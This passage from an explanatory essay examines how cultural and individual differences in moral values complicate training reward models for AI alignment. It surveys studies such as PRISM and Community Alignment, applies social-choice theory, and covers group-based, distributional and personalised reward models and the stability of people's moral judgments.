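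Some differences between countries are related to the conditions in which people live. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and players from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. Players chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries, but the results agree with earlier research. Awad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between a country's cultural distance from the United States in the World Values Survey and how much its players' choices differed from those of American players.

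Even a strong worldwide preference doesn't settle what a machine should do because, as Delphi's critics argued, a majority view isn't automatically right. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age, which contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the game, sparing the young over the old.

Differences in the weight people give to moral values also appear in everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues scored each society on how far its people put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Societies with higher scores were more permissive overall and more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. They estimate that overall permissiveness would differ by about 0.9 points on the six-point scale between Ethiopia and Sweden.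 A shared model could therefore usually rank behaviours correctly and still be too strict for one country or too lax for another.

### When does a different ranking become a different value?

Whether two societies share a value often depends on how abstractly we describe it. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, which they found was considered good everywhere. But they also cite an earlier survey in which only 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and another in which vengeance by a family group was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38. Similarly, most societies respected property but differed on who could own what, including whether people could own other people.

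A reward model has to score concrete responses, and societies that share an abstract value can still disagree about those. All societies value reciprocity, but if a user asks how to answer an insult to his brother, some societies would approve of a reply that urges revenge and others would be appalled by it. For a reward model, this is a difference in values, even if an anthropologist can trace both reactions to the same underlying value.

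Modern societies also disagree about abortion, divorce and homosexuality. In the survey of everyday norms, acceptance of these correlated at 0.90 with the score that separates Ethiopia from Sweden. So the evidence for a common core is strongest for everyday conduct and very abstract values, and weakest for concrete rules about sex, religion, punishment and status.

### What PRISM's participants preferred

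Reward models learn from annotators, not whole societies, so it matters which people developers ask. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They planned samples of 300 each in the United States and Britain, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and spread the rest across world regions. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

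Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote an opening message, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In a survey beforehand, most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

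The ranking of the 21 models changed with the participants' location. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, LLaMA-7b fell seven places in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. The order of the top ten models was unstable across random groups of 100 participants. Outside the two national samples, only about 900 participants covered the whole world.

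No model satisfied a majority. In the American sample, the most popular one won 45% of the time when people saw it beside three others, compared with 25% expected by chance. This shows that people disagreed, but not necessarily about values. They may have liked different writing styles or found several responses equally good. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged exactly the same thing. Preferences still differed when seven religious and seven non-religious people asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists.

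Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. Larger groups chose better, and all-male groups chose models that served the American population worse than those chosen by representative groups. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that raised the population's average satisfaction but left non-white participants worse off, so a developer who checked only the average would have considered the all-white group an improvement.

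### Annotators can't choose a response they never see

Recruiting more varied annotators helps only if the replies they compare also vary. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the developer can't learn about this difference from the labels, however carefully they chose the annotators.

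To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose among four responses in their own language. Three of the responses differed in their values, and the fourth was a default response from Meta's Llama. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts known from the World Values Survey: secular and rational values versus traditional and religious ones, or self-expression versus economic and physical security ("survival").

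People differed widely within every country. Most were near the middle on both contrasts, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side. Some of this spread is noise, because each person saw only about seven prompts for each contrast. Someone who picked among the three value-laden responses at random would typically land about 0.15 from the middle on a scale from 0 to 1. But noise can't explain the difference between people and language models. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their average scores were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side. Even if everyone who scored at or above the models' lowest scores counts as covered, the models covered only 41% of people.

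More random sampling didn't solve this. When a model gave four responses, at least one favoured traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one favoured survival values 30% of the time. Instructing a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The models could evidently express these values but rarely did by default.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether this matters for training. They had GPT-4o label responses to PRISM's opening prompts as someone with, say, traditional values would, then fine-tuned Llama models on those preferences with four standard methods. Training on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, made the Llama models barely more traditional. When trained on varied responses from a single model, they beat the Llama models that hadn't been fine-tuned in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o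 both labeled the responses and judged the results, so the exact percentages depend on how it interprets traditional values. But it did both for every set of responses, so this can't easily explain why only the varied ones worked.

PRISM therefore has varied participants but too little variety in the responses they rated. Its ratings probably understate how much people disagree, because many participants were never offered the answer they would have liked best.

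### Recruitment, language and instructions

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. The table compares it with PRISM and with HH, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 for training helpful and harmless assistants.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
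| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

HH has an average of almost 1,500 comparisons per annotator, so a reward model trained on it learns the common sense of 115 people in great detail. Community Alignment divides the work among more people, and their comparisons overlap, so researchers can measure how much annotators disagree about the same responses. But its annotators come from the same five countries as the survey, none of which are in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. They also work for a data-labelling platform, which may make them unusual in their own countries.

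Language affects the models' responses as well as who can take part. The models' lean towards secular and self-expressive values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses. A developer who writes all the candidate responses in English and then translates them would lose this variety.

The instructions given to participants determine which parts of common sense the data covers. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to hold some conversations about anything they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. Without guidance, people tended to talk about things like recipes, travel and popular culture. When asked for controversy, they turned to abortion, gender identity and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Which model did best also depended on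 the type of conversation. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. PRISM did not define a good response for participants. Developers who do give their annotators a definition are partly teaching the model their own common sense.

### Can a survey measure a model's culture?

Researchers can also give a trained model the same questionnaires that people answer. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced an early example, GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center to compare a model's answers with those of people in many countries. Early studies of models' cultural values tended to find them closest to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

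*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with survey results on six cultural dimensions. The answers for all the countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, and far from the survey results. This suggests that the models understated the differences between countries.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether such tests measure anything stable. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects what a question means, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.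 Reversing the options could therefore make a model's answers appear to match a different culture.

When the models compared job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to convey opposite cultural values, the models' preferences also changed with the rating scale, the role they were told to play, and whether they had to give reasons first.

They also tested whether a model can answer as people from a given country would. With a standard prompt, the models' answers differed from people's answers by an average of 6.14 times as much as answers from different countries differed from one another. With prompts optimised on real survey answers, the ratio was still 1.94. Part of this gap may come from the method of comparison, since a country's result averages many people's opinions, while a model has to pick one option. Even so, a user in Nigeria can't assume that a model told to answer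 as a Nigerian will reflect Nigerian common sense.

When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. Neither people nor reward models can therefore reliably infer a country's attitudes to hierarchy or risk from its individualism alone.

Khan and colleagues' most striking example concerns an earlier claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. That claim was based on making the model choose between two options. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries when they gave GPT-4o four options with no neutral one. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, for all pairs of 11 countries.

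Khan and colleagues accept that models' preferences may be stable in narrower settings, and they don't conclude that cultural tests are worthless. Newer models may also be steadier than the five they tested. Their objection most weakens claims that a particular model is closest to a particular country when those claims rest on one questionnaire in one format. Their results also cast doubt on the finding that models give nearly the same answers for every country, because the models they tested were erratic rather than bunched in the middle. Both studies still suggest that naming a country in the prompt is a poor way to elicit that country's values.

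The evidence about people is largely unaffected, since it doesn't depend on questioning models. The Moral Machine also forced players to choose, but the choices of indifferent players would tend to cancel out, so the lack of a neutral option probably didn't create the strongest preferences it found. Zhang and colleagues' main result also holds up fairly well, because they analysed free-form responses to ordinary requests, sampled each model repeatedly, and found the same lean in 21 models. But the result covers only two value contrasts, one set of prompts and one AI judge. The result of the training experiment is firmer still, because it measured what models could learn from the responses, which doesn't depend on what values, if any, the models hold.

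These tests examined models that write answers, whereas a reward model scores them. A reward model that scores each response separately avoids some of the problems, because it has no list of options to reverse. The difference in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma held across many wordings, so at least some of their leanings are stable. Researchers could also use Zhang and colleagues' survey to test for cultural leanings. They could have a reward model score the traditional, balanced and secular responses to each prompt, in all five languages, and compare the highest-scoring responses with those people in each country chose.

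## Can conflicting values be combined into one score?

Developers usually pool their annotators' labels and fit one reward model to them. When annotators disagree, the fitting procedure settles the disagreement by a voting rule that few developers deliberately chose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats RLHF as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

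### What one score does with a 55–45 split

Suppose a user asks how to answer a cousin who wants to borrow money again. Response A is a flat refusal, B is a refusal with an offer of other help, and C is an agreement to lend the money. Among the annotators, 55% rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A.

A 55% majority prefers A to B, and a majority of the same size prefers A to C, but everyone prefers B to C. B therefore has the highest average win rate, at 72.5% (45% against A and 100% against C), compared with 55% for A and 22.5% for C.

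If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model fits these choices best with scores of 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The table compares the model's predictions with what people chose.

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, and the model ranks B first although most people prefer A. But each response's average predicted win rate equals its real average. For A, the predictions of 37% and 73% average 55%, as its real results do. The loss reaches its minimum only when these averages match for every response. A higher score also means a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so the scores have to rank the responses by their average win rate.

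Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that reward models fitted in the usual way follow this rule whenever the model's input leaves out something that affects people's choices. Here, the missing information is who made each choice. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

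B may well be the better answer, since 45% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrow majority prefers. Critics object that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

Training makes the policy disproportionately favor whichever response ranks highest. Suppose a policy starts out giving A and B equally often, and the penalty for moving away from that starting point has a weight of 0.1. At the optimum, the policy gives B about 200 times as often as A. Users would see no sign that people were almost evenly divided.

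### Small choices that change the winner

Whether A or B gets the higher score depends on how often C appears in the comparisons, even though nobody prefers C to B. If developers draw the responses for each comparison at random from a language model's output, B comes first only if more than one in ten of those responses is C.

Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. It requires developers to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

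Cleaning the data can also change which option wins. Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which replaces one voting rule with another. In the loan example, this turns 55% for A into a clear win over both rivals, and the fitted model ranks A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by lying. If the 55% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 72.5% to 45%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 55%. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but an organised group might if it knew its labels would shape a model used by millions.

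### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose there are three equally large groups. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

A single score can't represent a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. It would give the same scores if people had no preference among the responses.

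The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind can't be avoided entirely. His theorem is about rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings, over three or more options, into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- Whether X ranks above Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put other options.
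- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else thinks.

The Borda count fails the second condition. Without C, A beats B by 55% to 45%, but adding C puts B ahead. Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

The theorem is about rules that have to work for every possible set of rankings, so it doesn't show that no shared reward model can be fair. Many real sets of rankings cause no trouble. If everyone agrees, one score can satisfy them all. Majority voting also gives a consistent ranking when the options lie along a line and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite. The loan example is like this, since its responses run from strict to lenient.

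The theorem also assumes that people supply only rankings. If developers could measure how strongly people feel, on a scale comparable between people, they could add up those strengths. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that gives different people different answers, because such a system doesn't need a collective ranking.

### Comparisons don't measure how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from a paragraph about the grants, and the other 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but users prefer the answer without the paragraph in 80% of comparisons, so a chatbot trained with a reward model based on those comparisons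 will learn to omit it.

The paper proves that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The usual method gets the ranking right if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition because the grants matter enormously to a few people.

How much benefit can this cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it with a ratio they call distortion. They divide the best average benefit that any policy could achieve by the average benefit of the policy a method produces, and take the worst case. In their model, each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

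$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(k\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

Here $u$ is the value to that user, and $k$ sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. With $k = 5$, a user picks the better response 99% of the time when the difference in value to them is as large as possible.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

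when there are many possible responses. For $k = 5$ this is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible benefit. The worst case resembles the Pell Grant example. A small minority gets great value from one response, while everyone else slightly prefers the others. If the groups have the right sizes, every comparison splits evenly, and the data contain no sign that one response is worth far more on average.

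Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion for $k = 5$ is above 2.5 and at most about 6.4. With a limit, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $k$, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper bound.

The exponential case arises when the comparisons mostly involve a response that the policy hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits that response well at the expense of the responses the policy has to choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be when the compared responses resemble the policy's own. The exponential case matters for a shared reward model because it would train many policies, most of which would write responses unlike the ones its annotators compared.

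These bounds describe the worst case, and nobody has shown that real preference data come close to them. Asking each person slightly more questions would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator instead of one can be enough to work out what types of people are in the population. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

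### Overruling everyone

A reward model can score one response above another even when everyone prefers the other. The Borda count never does this, but a real reward model can't give every response whatever score fits best. It computes scores from a response's features with one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can produce a model that scores Y above X even when every annotator prefers X. The model can also contradict the majority when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking that it could have represented.

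The failure occurs because a few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once. Suppose people all slightly prefer one draft of a message to an almost identical one, but disagree sharply about very different drafts. The loss depends mostly on the large, common differences, and the weights that best fit those may put the two similar drafts in the wrong order.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network of any fixed width with bounded parameters. For polynomials, this can happen with only three annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy also treat the principles of a written constitution as voters, in which case a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another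 could still get the higher score.

One positive result is that, for weighted sums and under some further assumptions, training respects unanimity if the compared responses differ equally in every direction and by equal amounts. Real datasets are nothing like this, but the result suggests that choosing comparisons more evenly might help. Even then, training can go against majority preferences.

Other researchers change the fitting procedure instead. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects unanimous preferences and consistent majority preferences if each annotator's ranking fits the features. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a correction to each response's score and find the smallest corrections that satisfy all unanimous preferences, and as many majority preferences as their method can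 keep when those form cycles.

New responses have no corrections, so another version penalises mistakes in the weighted sum itself. On real data from group deliberations, its scores contradicted unanimous or majority preferences 16.12% less often than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit did.

These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Large groups are rarely unanimous, and developers usually retrain the features along with the final weights. Preferences that are widespread but not unanimous are the more practical concern, because a procedure that can overrule everyone can also overrule 90% of people.

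### Separate scores for separate groups

If one score can't serve two groups, developers can learn a separate score for each. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first tested a single reward model on two groups with different preferences. They had GPT-4 play annotators from both groups, trained the model on the pooled labels, and varied the sizes of the groups. The table shows how often the model predicted each group's choices correctly.

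| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

For the minority, the model was already no better than chance at a ratio of 2:1, and at 10:1 it was wrong more often than right.

Their alternative starts by sorting annotators into groups without knowing who belongs where. The algorithm assigns each annotator to whichever reward model best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. It then trains one policy for everybody, with the aim of making the worst-off group as well off as possible:

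$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. In one test, judges simulating the two groups preferred the resulting policy to the original model 57.5% and 60.0% of the time. They preferred a policy trained on a single reward model with evenly sized groups to the original 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. The test used only 50 prompts, so these differences could partly be due to chance.

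If developers protect the worst-off group, a small group that is very hard to please can determine the policy for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It's also hard to tell which group is worst off. Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful, so developers have to put the groups' scores on a common scale before comparing them, and the labels don't determine that scale.

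A small group also supplies few labels. If a minority provides 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has only 100 comparisons to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority poorly when that group made up much less than about 20% of the data.

They propose a reward model with a shared part and a part for each group:

$$r_u(x, y) = \langle \phi(x, y),\, B\,w_u \rangle$$

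The features $\phi$ come from a language model. The matrix $B$ combines them into a small number of traits, such as brevity or correctness. Everyone's labels help train $B$. The weights $w_u$ set how much each trait matters to group $u$. A small group's labels then have to determine only a few weights, instead of a whole reward model.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with simulated groups. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In a maths task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred detailed explanations. The table shows the minority's average satisfaction. The last column is for a policy trained on the groups' true preferences.

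| Task | Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF | True preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Maths | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Maths | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.415 |
| Maths | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |

The shared part helped most when the minority was tiny. In the maths task, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied at least 15% of the data, presumably because the minority then had enough labels to train its own model and the shared traits had become a constraint. The researchers also built the groups to have something in common, and groups that disagree about religion or punishment might share fewer useful traits.

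This design comes closest to a shared model of common sense that allows for differences. It suits values that people share but rank differently, such as fairness and family loyalty, because the weights can represent those differences. But someone still has to decide which groups get weights, and a person may belong to several groups or be unlike most members of their own.

### Predicting a spread of judgments

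A reward model can also output a range of scores for each response instead of one, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another outputs a probability for each of a set of possible scores. For the flat refusal in the loan example, such a model should output a wide range, because some people like that response best and others like it least.

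They tested the idea on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Combining the two kinds of label creates a conflict that an ordinary reward model cannot detect. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time.

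The distributional models were slightly worse at first, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Judging each response by the bottom of its range reduced these figures to 20.3% and 13.4%, with little change in how well the models judged helpfulness. This method marks down anything that some annotators would strongly dislike.

The same caution would be a mistake in many everyday cases. A reply that draws on a grieving person's faith might comfort them more than anything else, but a cautious model would give it a lower score because other people would dislike it. A wide range also shows only that people disagree, not which side a particular user is on. The range is probably most useful as a warning that the system should ask the user instead of acting on the average.

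### Allowing cycles

Preference embeddings represent each response with several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each response gets an arrow with two coordinates, $v = (a, b)$, and the model predicts

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(a_i b_j - b_i a_j)$$

If every $b$ is 1, the expression in brackets becomes $a_i - a_j$, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each response tends to beat the next. If their squared length is 0.8, each response beats the next two thirds of the time, as in the three-group example.

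The model can now represent the cycle, but there is still no single best response. Nash learning from human feedback therefore trains a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. In the three-group example, that policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from single comparisons, even when the policy has to stay close to its starting point.

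Random answers might suit a request for a poem, but they're harder to defend in financial advice, where two people with the same problem could get opposite recommendations. When one response beats every other, as A does in the loan example, Nash learning always chooses it, and the 45% who like A least would never get the compromise. Nash learning's guarantee covers the worst case across all populations, so it doesn't imply that A is the better choice for this population.

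### A score for each person

Personalised reward models extend the group approach to individual users. Training a separate model for every user would need far too many labels, so most methods learn a shared set of components and estimate each user's weights on them from a few choices. Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment make this possible because they record which annotator made each choice.

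A system could also skip the weights and take the user's preferences from the prompt. One general reward model might then serve everyone, as long as it adjusts its scores to what each user asks for. *RMGAP*, the 2026 benchmark of diverse preferences, tests this ability. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same request, written in different styles. For each response, a language model rewrote the request so that only that response should fit. One item asks what armed robbery is. A terse, formal answer fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one fits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

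The best of 24 reward models picked the response a particular user wanted from four options only 49.27% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. With two options, the best was right 69.97% of the time. The leading model belongs to the Skywork family, which also came first on RewardBench 2, so a model that recognises generally better answers evidently may still be poor at recognising what a particular user wants.

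Some of the errors may come from the benchmark itself, since language models wrote both the requests and the responses, and people checked only a fifth of the items. The preferences also concern style, such as formality and length, not moral values. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make one reward model fit everybody by describing the user in the prompt. The requests already made the user's preference clear, and the best model still missed it half the time.

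### Personal preferences and common limits

The case for personalisation is strong when a response affects only the user. If some users want a blunt refusal for their cousin and others want a gentler one, each can have the version they prefer. A single score would needlessly impose one group's taste on the other. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here, because the users' preferences don't have to be combined into one ranking.

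But many requests affect other people. A user might ask whether to recommend a cousin for a job over a better-qualified stranger. A personalised model would favour the cousin for users who put family first. The answer also affects the stranger, but no amount of data about the user's preferences will represent the stranger's interests. The same problem arises when a user wants help to humiliate a colleague. Personalisation can also harm users. Halpern and colleagues note that it may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs, and that some researchers have called for limits on it.

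It then matters who sets the common limits. If developers set them, a few companies impose their values on everyone, but if a majority of annotators does, minorities may lose the protections they need most.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because they leave out much of what people mean by their values, and because some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They propose instead that each AI system be aligned with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role negotiate and agree on those standards.

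We already judge people this way. A good doctor follows standards of the profession that patients with very different values can accept, rather than doing whatever the patient wants or whatever would please the average member of the public. On this view, the stranger in the hiring example has a say because the standards for giving job references should be acceptable to applicants as well as the people who recommend them.

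One objection is that negotiation only moves the disagreement elsewhere. The parties may fail to agree, the powerful may dominate, and Arrow's theorem applies again if they vote. But unlike people who only supply anonymous labels, negotiators can give reasons, say how much something matters to them, and trade concessions. They also have far less to agree on, because people who disagree about how to live can still accept the same rules against fraud or threats.

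A system could combine agreed standards with personal scores by first ruling out responses that break the standards, then using the user's own reward model to choose among the rest. This prevents a strong enough personal preference from outweighing a standard, which could happen if the system added the scores together. But it also makes mistakes about the standards harder to override, because a system that mistook a harmless request for a harmful one would refuse it as firmly as a truly harmful one.

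## Do people's values change, or are their answers just noisy?

Reward models are trained on labels that come from choices people made on particular days. If someone chooses differently a week later, their values may have changed, or they may have been tired or undecided on one of the two days. Developers can't tell which from the labels alone, but they need to know before they decide whether to discount old labels, or which changes a model should follow.

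### The same question a few days later

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers to a moral question over a week or so. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient: child dependants, years of life the transplant would add, past violent crimes, drinking before diagnosis, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney.

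The researchers recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Their results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios came up twice in every session. The researchers reordered the facts and sometimes swapped the patients between left and right so that participants wouldn't remember these scenarios.

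Response stability is the share of showings in which a participant gave their usual answer to a repeated scenario. Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten showings has a response stability of 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split. They were also less consistent if they weighed many facts, and slightly less consistent if they took longer to answer, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

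A rate of 20% is higher than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin at each of ten showings would still give their more common answer about 62% of the time on average. A response stability of 80% is therefore about halfway between tossing a coin and perfect consistency.

People disagreed with each other most on the scenarios where they also changed their own answers most. A smaller study by several of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), had found the same pattern. Some of the disagreement between annotators may therefore come from each annotator's own inconsistency. If two annotators have identical values but each departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, they will agree on only 68% of pairs, which is close to the 63% agreement in one of the datasets that Galatolo and Beloucif used. Low agreement alone is thus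 weak evidence that annotators' values differ.

### Simpler rules or more random answers?

Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability, which is meant to capture changes in how a person weighs the facts. They fitted a small statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from one session and another to the answers from a later session. Both models then predicted the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons. If $p_{obs}$ is how often the predictions agree and $p_{exp}$ is how often they would agree by chance, model stability is

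$$\frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, their model stability is 0.6. Stability tended to be lower between sessions that were further apart, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

The researchers split participants at the median of each measure, and the resulting groups seemed to change in different ways:

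- The 196 people with steady answers simplified their reasoning. Over the sessions, they relied more on whichever fact mattered most to them.
- Another 55 gave unsteady answers although their models stayed fairly stable. They weighed many facts, in much the same way each time.
- The remaining 153 were unsteady on both measures. They used the most facts, and the weight they gave each one shifted between sessions. They also answered faster than the group of 55, which suggests that they deliberated less and answered more randomly.

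People may simplify because they are tired, in which case their early answers better reflect what they value. Or they may have worked out what they think by making choices, which would make the later answers better. Choices alone can't settle this, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. But stated reasons can also be unreliable. When participants rated the importance of each fact at the end of the study, those who had simplified still reported using more facts than their choices reflected.

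There is stronger evidence that the 153 people answered inconsistently than that their values changed. A model fitted to only 60 answers partly fits the noise in them, so random answering alone would make a person's weights appear to shift. This probably helps explain the correlation of 0.65 between the measures of inconsistency and value change.

Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. When each participant had their own reward model, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were inconsistent on both measures than for people who were consistent on both. For a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group. Noise alone could produce these gaps, since no model can predict random variation in people's answers.

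The growth in errors over time is better evidence of real change. For the least steady group, a model trained on one session became less accurate on later questions, and the trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training. Constant noise would make a model equally inaccurate throughout. Something evidently changed during the study, though participants may just have become more careless. The participants were laypeople choosing between imaginary patients, and doctors making real decisions might be more consistent.

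### Why one round of questions isn't enough

Developers usually ask each annotator about a pair once, and labels collected this way can't distinguish a divided population from one whose members waver.

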